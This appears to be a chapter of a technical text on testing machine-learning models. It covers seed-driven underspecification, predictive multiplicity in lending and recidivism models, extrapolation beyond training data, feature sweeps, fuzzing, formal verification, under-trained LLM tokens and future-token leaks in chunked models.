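The team trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on a large set of labelled photos called ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also took BiT, a larger network that had already trained on 300 million other images, and repeated its final training stage 30 times. The stress tests were severely distorted versions of the ImageNet photos, and ObjectNet, a set of photos that show familiar objects in varied settings and positions. These are the average accuracies, with the standard deviation between models in brackets:

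| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photos | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread in scores among ResNet-50 models was more than 20 times as wide on pixelated photos as on ordinary ones. A model's score on ordinary photos did little to predict how well it handled the distortions. Even on ordinary photos, where their accuracies were almost identical, two ResNet-50 models gave different answers for 16% of images on average. On ObjectNet they differed on 51%.

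However, most of the loss of accuracy was common to all the models. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points, and a seed one standard deviation better than average reduced that loss by only 2.4 points. A stress test on a single model would have revealed the large loss. Retraining also showed that two teams running the same code could report results a few points apart.

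The next experiment used ten copies of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease in photos of the retina, all trained on photos from four types of camera. The copies differed more in how well they ranked patients by risk on photos from a fifth type than on the ordinary test set. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on the first four types but clearly different calibration on the fifth, so a clinic with that camera could get quite different probabilities depending on which copy it installed.

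For language, the researchers trained BERT, a model with 340 million weights, from scratch five times, and then trained each version 20 times on a further task. One task was to work out which person a pronoun referred to, and all 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test used sentences whose wording settles the answer, and measured how far the models relied on gender stereotypes about jobs instead. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. On a task of judging whether two sentences had similar meanings, it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. More accurate models relied on stereotypes about as much as less accurate ones, so a team could choose a model with weaker stereotypes and lose little or no accuracy.

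D'Amour and colleagues found a similar result with health records. They trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 patients, using three network designs and five seeds for each. Hospital staff often order extra blood tests, at unusual hours, for patients they are worried about. A model can use the timing as a clue, but the clue may not hold at a hospital with different routines. When the researchers shifted the times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant, performance fell and the spread between models widened. Two models that differed only in their seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients. In a preliminary test, a model trained without the time of day did just as well on held-out data, so removing this clue was an easy fix.

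The problem also occurs in simple linear models. The team built 1,000 linear formulas that predict the pressure inside a person's eye from their genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a formula can use any variant in such a group. The formulas did about equally well on British participants, but their results varied much more on non-British participants. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135.

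### Counting the disagreements

Models of nearly equal accuracy can make conflicting predictions for the same case, which is called predictive multiplicity. The spread in their average scores does not show how many individuals get a different decision. Suppose two yes-or-no classifiers are each 90% accurate on the same 1,000 cases, so each makes 100 mistakes. If they share *k* mistakes, they disagree on 200 − 2*k* cases, which ranges from 0 when they share all their mistakes to 200 when they share none. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would share about 10 and disagree on about 180 cases.

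With more than two models, researchers first have to decide which ones count as equally good. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given type whose accuracy is within a margin ε of the best model's. If the best accuracy is 90% and ε is 0.01, every model with at least 89% accuracy is in the set. The set is named after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give believable but incompatible accounts of the same crime.

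*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, by Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), defines two measures for models that output probabilities. Ambiguity is the gap between the highest and lowest prediction for a case, averaged over all cases. Discrepancy is the average difference between the predictions of the two models that differ most. For yes-or-no decisions, ambiguity becomes the share of cases on which at least two models disagree, and discrepancy becomes the largest share on which any single pair of models disagrees.

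A small example shows why the two measures can differ. Three models predict whether five applicants will repay:

| Applicant | Model A | Model B | Model C | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repay | Repay | Repay | Repaid |
| 2 | Repay | Repay | Default | Repaid |
| 3 | Repay | Default | Repay | Repaid |
| 4 | Default | Default | Default | Defaulted |
| 5 | Default | Repay | Repay | Repaid |

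Each model is 80% accurate. The models conflict on applicants 2, 3 and 5, so ambiguity is 60%. Any two models disagree on two applicants, so discrepancy is 40%. Adding models to the set can raise ambiguity but never lower it, and a single unusual model can raise it a lot.

The conflict ratio measures disagreement about one person and is less sensitive to a single odd model. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, define it as the share of models that give the minority prediction for that person, so it is at most one half. It is zero for applicant 1 and one third for applicant 2. The researchers suggest that decision-makers use the ratio to pick out cases that need human judgement.

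They also suggest using the ratio to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document accuracy for "specific persons". This is one possible reading, but the phrase continues "or groups of persons", so a provider could argue that accuracy figures for groups are enough.

A high conflict ratio does not always indicate a repairable defect. In an artificial dataset that Frohnapfel and colleagues built, half of the points lay in a region where the two labels were mixed at random. No model could do better than guess in that region, and the ideal conflict ratio was one half. A bank would still want to know that its model's decision about an applicant in such a region was close to a coin toss, but more work on the model would not help.

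### How often good models disagree

Actual results can be far from the worst case the arithmetic allows. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied the prediction of reoffending in Catalonia, where prisons have used a statistical tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Using records of about 17,500 releases, they trained simple scoring formulas, which add up whole-number points for each risk factor. Starting from ten seeds, they found 78 formulas whose training error was within one percentage point of the lowest found and whose error rates were similar for different groups of prisoners.

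On average, two of the 78 formulas made the same prediction for 91% of people released in 2019. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people. Singh and Castillo also proved a lower limit on average agreement, which depends on the number of models and their average accuracy. For 78 models that are right 65% of the time, roughly the accuracy of their basic formulas, the limit is about 54%. The formulas weighted the risk factors quite differently, but they tended to make the same mistakes, and most disagreements were about people close to the cut-off.

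Models from other pipelines may disagree more. Singh and Castillo required the predicted risk to rise with every adverse factor and limited the differences between groups. They suggest that these requirements may have excluded models that would have disagreed more. Frohnapfel and colleagues compared more than two million small decision trees trained on COMPAS, an American dataset about reoffending, and found at least one conflict for 52% of people. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a set of two million models has many more chances to contain a conflict than a set of 78.

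When the formulas disagree about a person, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest of the 78 risk scores, because they hold that doubt should favour the prisoner. The table compares this policy with their basic scoring formulas and with a rule that always predicts "will not reoffend". The figures for that last rule follow from the 29% reoffending rate in the test data.

| Method | Accuracy | Reoffenders missed | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged |
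|---|---|---|---|
| Basic scoring formulas | 64.6% | 17.0% | 43.0% |
| Lowest of 78 scores | 71.2% | 31.1% | 27.8% |
| Always "will not reoffend" | 71% | 100% | 0% |

The policy's higher accuracy is not very impressive, since the constant rule is about as accurate. The policy produces fewer false alarms but misses more reoffenders. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs a longer stay in prison against a new crime. Singh and Castillo prefer the policy because overestimating the risk harms the prisoner, who has little chance of contesting the score.

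### The cheapest test that separates two models

A tester who suspects that a model relies on the wrong clue needs an input on which the right and wrong clues lead to different answers. Such inputs may never occur in the original data. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using images of three handwritten digits. If the first digit is below 5, it selects the left of the other two digits, and otherwise it selects the right. The label is 1 if the selected digit is at least 5. In the training images, digits of 5 or more were close to red and smaller ones close to green, so a network could get every label right by reading either the shapes or the colours.

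Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on held-out images. When the researchers changed one digit in an image, the networks' answers differed from the shape rule's 26% of the time, as often as the colour rule's answers did. More images of the same kind could not have helped, since both rules fit all of them. When one digit in ten had a random colour and there was enough training data, the error on edited images fell to 3%.

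Retraining with new seeds could easily have missed this problem. Khanzadeh and colleagues also trained three specially structured networks, each with its own seed, on images where colour always matched size. All three relied on colour, although the data also allowed them to rely on shape. Because the pipeline consistently led to the same solution, the networks would probably have performed similarly on most stress tests. Similar results across seeds are therefore weak evidence that a pipeline is well specified.

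One method narrows down candidate explanations of a network by testing the network on edited images. It starts with every candidate that fits the observed images and finds the smallest edit for which two candidates predict different outputs. It then runs the network on the edited image, drops the candidates that the network's output contradicts, and repeats these steps until no edit below a set limit can separate those that remain. For images of coloured digits, changing a digit fully from green to red counts as 1, a partial colour change counts as the corresponding fraction, and replacing a digit with one from the other size group counts as 1. If the true explanation was among the original candidates, all the remaining ones match the network, within a small tolerance, on every permitted edit below the limit.

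With a cost limit of 0.5, this took 13.6 edits per image, at a total cost of 4.0. Choosing edits at random gave a total cost of 33.9. Choosing at random only from edits that separate two candidates gave 5.3, so most of the reduction comes from avoiding uninformative edits, and searching for the lowest-cost edit reduces the total a little further.

The guarantee fails if none of the candidates is right. The researchers built three networks with an internal shortcut that no candidate included, and let the tester set one of the network's internal values directly. With a cost limit of 1, 97% of these runs ended in a false guarantee because the candidates agreed with one another and were all wrong. Trying 20 more random edits exposed 69% of the false guarantees. A tester using a targeted method should therefore keep some random tests as a check. The networks in this audit had a separate, easily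 readable value for each digit. In an ordinary network, the tester would first need a way to locate such values.

### Whether the spread is only sampling noise

Stress tests often use small groups, where chance alone can move a score by several points. A wide spread of scores on these tests could therefore come from sampling variance rather than from differences between the models.

The spread on the distorted photos is too large to be explained by chance. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a standard deviation of at most about 0.2 points with 50,000 images and an average accuracy of 19.7%, but the observed standard deviation was 2.4 points. The spread on ObjectNet was much smaller. D'Amour and colleagues calculated that if errors fell at random among the models, they would see that much variation 0.2% of the time for ResNet-50 and less often for BiT. For the unfamiliar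 retinal camera, which had only 287 test images, a test that allowed for the sample size gave a probability of 0.7%.

The evidence on skin disease is weaker. Ten copies of a diagnostic network seemed to vary more in accuracy on some skin types than overall. The researchers shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation chance would produce. Only one of the four types showed unusually large variation, which the shuffled labels matched or exceeded 3% of the time. If the four tests are independent, the chance of at least one result that extreme is about 11%. The researchers describe this result as exploratory.

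Seed variation also differs from sampling noise in that a larger test set does not remove it. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, examined what this means for claims that one medical-imaging method beats another. For programs that outline tumours or organs, they calculate the uncertainty in the difference between two methods, A and B, as

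SE² = (*s*A² + *s*B² − 2*r* *s*A *s*B) / *n* + δA² + δB².

Here *n* is the number of test scans, *s* is how much a method's score varies from scan to scan, *r* is the correlation between the two methods' scores, and δ is the standard deviation between seeds. Only the first part shrinks as *n* grows.

They set *s* to 0.197, *r* to 0.67 and δ to 0.01, on a scale where a perfect outline scores 1. With 100 scans, a method would need a lead of about 0.027 to keep the risk of a false claim below 5% if seeds made no difference, and about 0.035 if seed variation is included. With unlimited scans, the required lead would fall to zero without seed variation, but only to about 0.023 with it. In their simulations, Sanchez and colleagues found that confidence required a lead of more than 3 points, and that a 1-point lead was very likely to produce a false claim however large the test set.

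Each team needs to measure the seed variation in its own pipeline, because the 3-point threshold does not suit every test. The estimates of seed variation came from test sets of 16 to 188 cases, and Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation on larger ones. The ResNet-50 models varied by only 0.1 points on ordinary photos, which would reduce the minimum lead to about 0.2 points.

### Whether averaging solves the problem

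If the bank trained many models and averaged their predictions, no single seed would decide an applicant's result. Averaging often improves accuracy too. But a few models may not be enough for borderline cases. Suppose 45% of the models the pipeline could return would approve an applicant, and the bank trains five at random and takes a majority vote. The chance of approval is 41%, so the result still depends heavily on which five models the bank trained. With 101 models the chance is about 16%, and with 1,001 it is below 0.1%.

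In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) study this variation between small groups of models. They score each case by how far the average prediction is from the cut-off, then subtract the average change in the individual models' predictions when the input moves slightly. Cases with low scores go to a human expert. In their experiments, auditing a group of models this way let fewer wrong predictions through than auditing one model, but sent moderately more cases to the expert. They also warn that models can agree and all be wrong, and that a measure of consistency may miss these errors.

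Averaging models does not help with structural failures, since every model has the same fault. It can also work poorly against underspecification. If three of ten equally accurate models handle a new camera well, the average includes seven that do not. D'Amour and colleagues point out that choosing a model by a suitable stress test may give better results than averaging them all.

Haghighat and colleagues tried to make the models agree with each other. They trained a variety of models on each of four datasets and kept the best 25. Their procedure finds two models that differ strongly and collects the validation cases where one gives a clearly higher probability than the other. It then takes the model with the larger error on those cases and shifts its predictions towards the true labels and the group's average. It keeps the change only if the error falls.

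This procedure reduced the rate at which pairs of models differed by more than 0.05 by 91% to 99.8%. Its effect on accuracy ranged from a relative loss of 0.7% to a gain of 2.6%. Haghighat and colleagues note that voting left the disagreement unchanged, which was inevitable because voting combines the models' outputs without altering the models. The procedure requires correct labels for the disputed cases. It could not settle how the loan model should treat applicants unlike any in the validation data, and with the bank's premature labels it would make the models agree on the wrong answer.

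### The cost of training many models

Training a large language model once can take months and a great deal of money, so almost no one can train it 50 times. Training many small models has a modest cost. On the COMPAS data, Frohnapfel and colleagues found conflicts for 48% of people with 500 decision trees, close to the 52% they found with the full set of more than two million.

How the models differ can matter more than how many there are. On the artificial dataset, 10,000 trees trained on the same 8,000 points, with different settings and seeds, badly underestimated the conflicts in the region of mixed labels. Just 200 trees, each trained on a random sample of 800 of those points, gave a much closer estimate. The same happened with 253 trees on American census data about employment. Changing the training rows adds some ordinary sampling variance, which D'Amour and colleagues excluded by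 keeping the data fixed, but the source of the variation hardly matters to an applicant who wants to know whether the decision was arbitrary. In the artificial and employment experiments, Frohnapfel and colleagues counted models as comparable if they were up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best. A bank would probably set a stricter limit and find fewer conflicts.

These results come mainly from small models and do not show that a few runs are enough for a large one. If one in ten models from a pipeline would reject a particular applicant, five training runs have a 59% chance of producing no such model, and a 95% chance of producing at least one takes 29 runs. A few runs can therefore miss that a pipeline is underspecified, though they prove it if they produce models that score equally but behave differently.

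Developers can avoid most of the computation by repeating only the last stage of training, as D'Amour and colleagues did with BiT and the medical networks, but this misses variation from the earlier stages. In the BERT experiments, the random seed used in the first stage also affected how strongly the final models relied on stereotypes.

A team that can do only one training run can still stress-test the resulting model. For a release decision, this is the more direct check, because customers will use that model and not others the pipeline might have produced. The results apply only to that model, so a team that retrains with the same code and a new seed has to run the tests again.

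## Inputs outside the usual range

Stress tests cover situations that the developers have thought of. Once the loan model is in use, it will also receive forms unlike any in the training table. Such forms fall in input ranges where training data was sparse or absent, so predictions there had little effect on the training loss or the held-out accuracy. The model still returns a probability for such an applicant, and that probability looks like any other.

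### Four kinds of unusual input

Suppose the bank's training table has incomes from 15,000 to 250,000, ages from 18 to 80, and up to five missed payments. The bank has made loans of up to 10,000 and loans of at least 40,000, but none in between. A simple safeguard is to set a minimum and maximum for each feature and reject any form with a value outside these limits.

| Kind of input | Example | Do the limits catch it? | What the bank should do |
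|---|---|---|---|
| Value beyond the training range | Ten missed payments | Yes | Refuse a prediction, unless there is a good reason to trust the model there |
| Rare combination of ordinary values | A 19-year-old who earns 240,000 | No | Use the prediction only if further tests support it |
| Gap inside the range | A loan of 25,000 | No | Use the prediction if the model behaves similarly on both sides of the gap |
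| Invalid input | An age of −5 | Usually | Refuse and ask for a correction |

Limits don't catch a mistaken input that falls within them. If the bank offers terms of 3 to 120 months, an applicant who wants five years and types "5" will get a prediction for a five-month loan.

How to handle a value outside the training range depends on the feature. A tree ensemble trained on this table has no income cut-offs above 250,000, so it treats an income of 900,000 as if it were 250,000. This is probably harmless, since the applicant should be at least as able to repay as someone earning 250,000. But it also treats ten missed payments like five, which understates the risk. The bank could let the model score the high earner and send the applicant with ten missed payments to a loan officer.

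### How different models continue a curve

Suppose a team trains several models on points from the curve *y* = *x*², with *x* between 0 and 10, and then tests each one at *x* = 20, where the correct value is 400.

A tree ensemble stays near 100, the highest value in its training data. A ReLU network gives about 300. Each of its neurons outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if the sum is negative, so the network's curve consists of straight pieces and continues in a straight line beyond the last bend. The slope near *x* = 10 is about 20, so increasing *x* by another 10 adds about 200 to 100. A fitted quadratic gives 400, but only because somebody chose the right kind of formula.

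All three models can have almost no error on held-out points between 0 and 10, so the usual test does not reveal the problem. Checking that *x* is at most 10 would catch it immediately.

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues fitted straight lines to ReLU networks' predictions outside the training range. R², the share of the variation in the predictions that the line accounts for, was above 0.99 every time. They also proved that the predictions of very wide two-layer networks approach a straight line in any direction away from the origin. Such networks therefore miss quadratics and square roots outside the range, but they can continue a straight-line relationship correctly if the training data extends in every direction. Errors were much larger when one feature had been constant throughout training, because the network then had no way to learn that feature's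 effect.

The function inside each neuron also affects how a network behaves outside the usual range. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that ReLU networks head towards infinity, while networks that use the S-shaped function tanh level off. But it is risky to predict a network's behaviour from a single neuron. The GELU network measured in *Exactness at Inference* (2026) diverged on both sides, even though a neuron that uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, is flat on one side and straight on the other.

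A gap inside the range usually causes smaller errors, because there is data on both sides. If the training points between 2 and 8 are missing, a straight line across the gap gives 34 at *x* = 5, where the right answer is 25. A tree ensemble jumps from about 4 to about 64 somewhere in the gap, so its prediction at *x* = 5 is wrong by at least 20 whether the jump comes before or after that point.

### Why limits miss rare combinations

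Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TabularMath*, tested extrapolation on 100 tables generated from school maths problems. A table might list prices, discounts and tax rates, with the final cost as the answer. Each method trained on 102 rows and predicted the answers for another 26. In one version, the researchers picked the 26 rows at random. In the other, they picked the rows with the largest answers. These are the shares of answers that were right to the nearest whole number:

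| Method | Random rows | Rows with the largest answers |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, a tree ensemble | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| TabPFN v2.5, a neural network for small tables | 39.5% | 7.8% |
| Quadratic formula | 42.0% | 38.0% |
| PySR, a program that searches for formulas | 81.9% | 76.1% |

TabPFN's median R² was 0.999 on random rows and 0.76 on the rows with the largest answers, so it followed the general trend while missing most exact values. Raising the number of rows from 128 to 2,048 improved its accuracy by 22.5 points on random rows but only 0.4 points on the largest answers. The comparison favors formula methods because a short program computed every answer without noise. The formula methods also used only the main inputs, while the others were given extra columns, such as whether a number was even. No short formula determines who will default on a loan, so a quadratic formula might do much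 worse at predicting defaults.

Limits on the inputs would not have helped much, because every main input was within its training range in 82.3% of the rows with the largest answers. Even so, 96.2% of the answers were higher than any in training. Suppose a shop has sold up to 100 items at a time and charged up to 100 for an item, but has never had an order of 5,000 or more. An order for 90 items at 90 each would come to 8,100, more than any past order, even though both inputs are within their past ranges.

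Limits miss unusual combinations of values because they check one feature at a time. If two features nearly always rise together, and a tester divides each into ten bands, the training data might fill only 10 of the 100 combinations, but the limits accept all 100. Limits also miss gaps within a single feature's range, because they check only the minimum and maximum. A limit on the output would not expose the tree ensemble's mistakes either, because the ensemble's predictions never leave the training range.

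### Sweeps and expected directions

A feature sweep varies one feature while holding the others fixed. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, used sweeps on models that predict whether a patient will be alive ten years after treatment for prostate cancer. They had records of 85,432 patients, with 23 features for each. A sweep of cancer stage worked like this:

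1. They listed all the stages in the data in order, from least to most advanced.
2. They set every test patient to the lowest stage, left the rest of each record unchanged, and ran the model.
3. They averaged the predictions and repeated this for each of the other stages.
4. They plotted the average predicted survival against stage.

With ten stages and 17,087 test patients, this takes about 171,000 predictions, which is very little work for a tree ensemble.

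Predicted survival should fall as the stage of prostate cancer rises, but the model's predictions went up and down. The same happened with the level of PSA, a blood protein used as a marker for the disease, and with a score for how abnormal the cells look. The model was trained on 68,345 patients, and the reversals occurred both where data was plentiful and where it was sparse, so a lack of data cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that noise in the data also contributes. Limits on the inputs would not have caught any of these reversals, because every value tested came from a real patient.

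Vallon and colleagues surveyed five clinicians to learn how doctors expect different features to affect survival. They picked out the features for which a majority agreed that an increase always raises or always lowers the chance of survival, then discussed these with a specialist. This left nine features, including age and cancer stage. An increase in any of them should lower the chance of survival.

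They then retrained the model with these directions as constraints, and the new curves had no reversals. A tree ensemble learns by repeatedly splitting patients into groups. With a constraint on cancer stage, the training program rejects any split that would give the more advanced group a higher predicted survival, and it keeps later splits consistent with the constraint.

The constraints did not reduce accuracy. Both models had an AUC of 0.77, meaning each ranked a random survivor above a random non-survivor 77% of the time. The constrained model did better when trained on only 100 or 200 patients. With more patients, the two scored about the same, although their predictions for individual patients still differed. Constraints that contradicted the clinicians' knowledge reduced performance, so someone who knows the field has to set the constraints' directions.

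In a separate experiment, six clinicians compared explanations of the two models' predictions for 216 patients, without knowing how the models differed. The further apart the explanations were, the more often the clinicians preferred the constrained model. The evidence is modest because only one clinician saw each patient and the models had trained on data from just 400 patients.

Averaging a sweep's results across patients can hide errors that cancel out, so testers should also plot some patients individually. These plots can expose glitches between neighbouring values too. A sweep can also create impossible patients, for example by changing the tumour stage but not the overall cancer stage.

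A direction constraint does not make extrapolation accurate. If a tree ensemble outputs 100 for every *x* above 10, its output never falls as *x* rises, so it satisfies the constraint, but it is still wrong by 300 at *x* = 20.

### Boundaries and combinations

A boundary test tries values at and around the edges of each range. For missed payments, a tester might try −1, 0, 5, 6 and 50, as well as a blank. The tester usually doesn't know the correct probability, but can check that the program rejects −1 and doesn't rate six missed payments as safer than five. With 20 features and six values each, this takes 120 predictions per applicant. Boundary tests are good at finding missing input checks and wrong units, but they do not test values well inside the ranges.

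To find rare combinations, a tester can divide each feature into bands and count the training rows in each combination. Ten features with five bands each have 9,765,625 full combinations, far too many to check. But there are only 45 pairs of features, and each pair has 25 combinations of bands, for a total of 1,125. The tester proceeds in four steps:

1. Count the training rows in each of the 1,125 combinations.
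2. List those with few rows or none.
3. Cross out the impossible ones, such as an 18-year-old with 30 years of work experience.
4. Build test forms that cover the rest, run the model, and check the predictions with sweeps or against other models.

One form covers 45 combinations, so covering all 1,125 takes at least 25 forms, and a few dozen are usually enough. Counting the rows takes a single pass through the table. The count shows where the model had little data to learn from, but not whether its predictions there are wrong. It also doesn't reveal gaps that involve three or more features. For example, the bank may have many applicants who fit any two of the descriptions young, high-earning and self-employed, but nobody who fits all three.

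A model can learn the wrong rule when some combinations are missing from its training data. Xu and colleagues give the example of a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts. A tester who counted combinations of animal and background would find no photos of camels on grass and could collect some.

### Disagreement between models

When the right answers are unknown, a tester can train several models, run them all on unlabelled inputs, and examine the inputs where their predictions differ most. *Improving predictions by nonlinear regression models from outlying input data* (2020) describes a small experiment in which three groups of neural networks, each with a different activation function, were trained on 100 noisy points. The groups' average predictions were very similar within the training range and quite different outside it. This method can catch rare combinations of input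 values that pass the limits, but it requires several training runs.

Retraining the same kind of model may not reveal that a prediction is unreliable. Ten tree ensembles trained on *x*² with different seeds will all give about 100 at *x* = 20, where the correct answer is 400. Comparing them with a ReLU network, which would give 300, would show that the prediction is uncertain. Comparing different kinds of model also worked in the prostate-cancer study, where a neural network and a tree ensemble trained on the same data produced very different curves for cancer stage.

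### Guided fuzzing

Random inputs are a poor way to test an image classifier, because random pixels look like static. Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Defuse*, kept their generated images realistic by training a second network that compresses an image into 10 or 15 numbers and rebuilds it from them. The search then went as follows:

1. Compress a training image and change the numbers slightly.
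2. Rebuild the image, which now looks a little different.
3. Keep it if the classifier's answer differs from the original image's label.
4. Group similar failures, and have a person check each group and give it the right label.

When images are sorted into groups and each group needs only one label, a person has far fewer images to check. On a traffic-sign classifier with 98.7% test accuracy, this method exposed whole groups of errors, including a style of 50 km/h sign that the classifier labelled as 80 km/h. Developers can then train the classifier further on the failures.

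The main drawback is having to train the second network. The method also stays close to the training images, so it finds small gaps between them but not the effects of changes such as a new country's signs. The more recent soft-assertion fuzzer for numerical bugs can search further from the data because it has an oracle for each function it tests.

### Proving a property over a whole region

A fuzzer that finds no failures may have missed the inputs that cause them. Formal verification covers every input in a region. The tester states a property, such as "no applicant with at least four missed payments gets a default probability below 0.2". A program then proves the property, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time.

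A tester can prove such a property by calculating bounds on the network's output. For example, the tester might want to prove that a tiny network with output max(0, *x*) − 2 × max(0, *x* − 0.5) never outputs less than −0.5 for *x* between 0 and 1. The first term lies between 0 and 1, and so does the amount subtracted from it. These bounds only show that the output lies between −1 and 1, which doesn't rule out values below −0.5.

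The program can split the region in two and try again. For *x* up to 0.5, nothing is subtracted, so the output is between 0 and 0.5. For *x* from 0.5 to 1, the first term is at least 0.5 and the program subtracts at most 1, so the output is at least −0.5. Together, these bounds prove the property.

Large models may need an enormous number of splits, and the solver that searched tree ensembles for glitches ran out of time on some ensembles. If the released program enforces minimum and maximum limits on its inputs, the proof only has to cover inputs within those limits. The tester also has to rule out impossible inputs, or the solver may return an applicant who could never exist.

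### Tokens that training hardly touched

Language models can also receive unusual inputs, such as tokens that rarely occur in their training text. A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts these numbers. Developers usually build the vocabulary separately, often from a smaller collection of text. A string that is common in that collection, such as the name of a busy forum user, can get its own token even if it hardly ever occurs in the training text. The model then learns little about the token and may respond to it with nonsense. Input limits don't catch these tokens, because every token in the vocabulary is a valid input.

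In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) look for these tokens in two stages. They first rank tokens by their embeddings. In many models, a token's input embedding changes only when the token appears in the training text, apart from a setting that may slowly shrink it towards zero, so a very short embedding is suspicious. If a model uses the same embeddings for input and output, the researchers instead measure how close each one is to the average for tokens known to be unused. In the second stage, they prompt the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens, and confirm a token if the model gives it a probability below 1%.

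The ranking greatly reduces the number of tokens that need testing. Prompting the open model OLMo with all 49,575 tokens confirmed 191, while prompting it with only the 993 top-ranked tokens confirmed 175. Developers who have the training text could use the even simpler method of counting how often each token occurs. In OLMo, the embeddings closely tracked these counts.

Across the models they tested, Land and Bartolo typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary as under-trained. The source of the vocabulary affected the number of confirmed tokens. GPT-NeoX, whose vocabulary came from its own training data, had 10, while GPT-J, which reused an older model's vocabulary, had 200.

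Figures for recent models are much higher, mainly because the tests are different. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. Depending on the model, 11.86% to 19.50% of tokens failed at least one task. Language models often miscount letters in ordinary words, so failing to repeat a token is a better sign that it is under-trained. The paper's counts imply that between 6.8% and 9.6% of tokens failed the repetition task. Even this range probably overestimates the share of under-trained tokens, because the test required an exact copy and included fragments of characters, which Land and Bartolo left out.

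In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) screened GPT-OSS-120B using only its weights and flagged 9,819 tokens, or 4.88% of the vocabulary. One is a Chinese token that users had already reported. The flagged tokens are candidates, and a developer would still have to run the model to confirm them.

Strange replies can have causes other than under-trained tokens. Tang and colleagues cite *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a report about Claude Opus 5, as evidence that recent models still have the problem. But the prompt in that report refers to text "below" and then stops, and the report's author suspects that the model was continuing an unfinished message.

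Under-trained tokens can cause mistakes that look like ordinary confusion. One model took "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, for a fort-building game, but answered correctly when the name was split into "fort" and "awesome". Tang and colleagues built a table that replaces each faulty token with a sequence of better-trained tokens that spell the same text. The table repaired 85.1% of the faulty tokens on average and left all other tokens unchanged.

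A cruder repair, deleting the rules that create the faulty tokens, raised the failure rate of Qwen3.8-27B from 11.86% to 12.74%. The tokenizer builds some normal tokens from the faulty ones, such as "Infrastructure" from "rastructure", so deleting the rules broke those too.

### A defect that short inputs cannot show

A test can also miss a defect if it only uses inputs of the usual length. A language model's calculation at each position should depend only on the token there and the ones before it. If information leaks back from later tokens, the training loss will be lower than it should be, because the model has partial access to the word it is supposed to predict, which does not exist yet when the model is in use.

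Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, test for such leaks by running a model on two texts that differ only in the last token. The results at every earlier position should be identical. They compare these results at every layer, so the first layer with a difference shows where the leak begins. Eight public models passed the test on 48-token texts.

Some models process text in chunks and pass a summary from each chunk to the next. A text of 48 tokens fits into one chunk, so the code that connects chunks never does any real work. The researchers read six implementations of this code and found that two, for the models Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, added up numbers along the wrong axis. They then ran longer tests:

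| Model | Chunk size | Longest clean test before the leak | Shortest test with a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zamba2-1.2B | 256 | 257 | 320 |
| Nemotron-H-8B | 128 | 128 | 192 |

An ordinary boundary test of Zamba2 at 255, 256 and 257 tokens would have missed the defect. At 257, the second chunk contains only the token that the test changes, so the leak has no earlier position in that chunk to reach. The tester has to use inputs that extend well past the boundary. Correcting the faulty lines reduced the differences to exactly zero in both models.

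The defect is in the fallback code that runs when certain optional, faster routines are missing, as on an ordinary processor. Kim and colleagues could not test the faster version, which may not have the defect.

A simpler check would have found the leak too. It also changes a later token, but compares only the model's final outputs. The researchers planted 96 faults in four models to compare the methods:

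| Method | Faults detected | Faults traced to the right layer |
|---|---|---|
| New layer-by-layer test | 96 | 96 |
| Comparison of final outputs | 96 | 0 |
| Gradient-based test | 96 | 96 |
| Inspection of the attention mask | 0 | 0 |

Developers often check only the attention mask, the setting that is supposed to block later tokens. The mask was correct in every case because the planted faults were elsewhere. Comparing the final outputs is enough to decide whether to release a model. The layer-by-layer test helps with the repair and takes less compute than the gradient-based test.

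Two other models showed differences of about 0.00001. To check whether these were leaks, the researchers increased the change to the input by a factor of up to 10,000. The differences stayed nearly the same, which suggests rounding, whereas Zamba2's grew about 300-fold.

Three Falcon-H1 models loaded incorrectly and gave the same output for every input. The test found no defects in them, but it also missed every fault that the researchers planted. A clean result therefore counts only if the same test can detect a planted fault in the same loaded model.

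Limiting inputs to one chunk would have prevented the leak in Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, but it would also have made the models useless for long texts. A developer can instead read the chunk size from the model's settings and test with inputs several times that long.

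## Diagnosing training faults with rules, classifiers and language models

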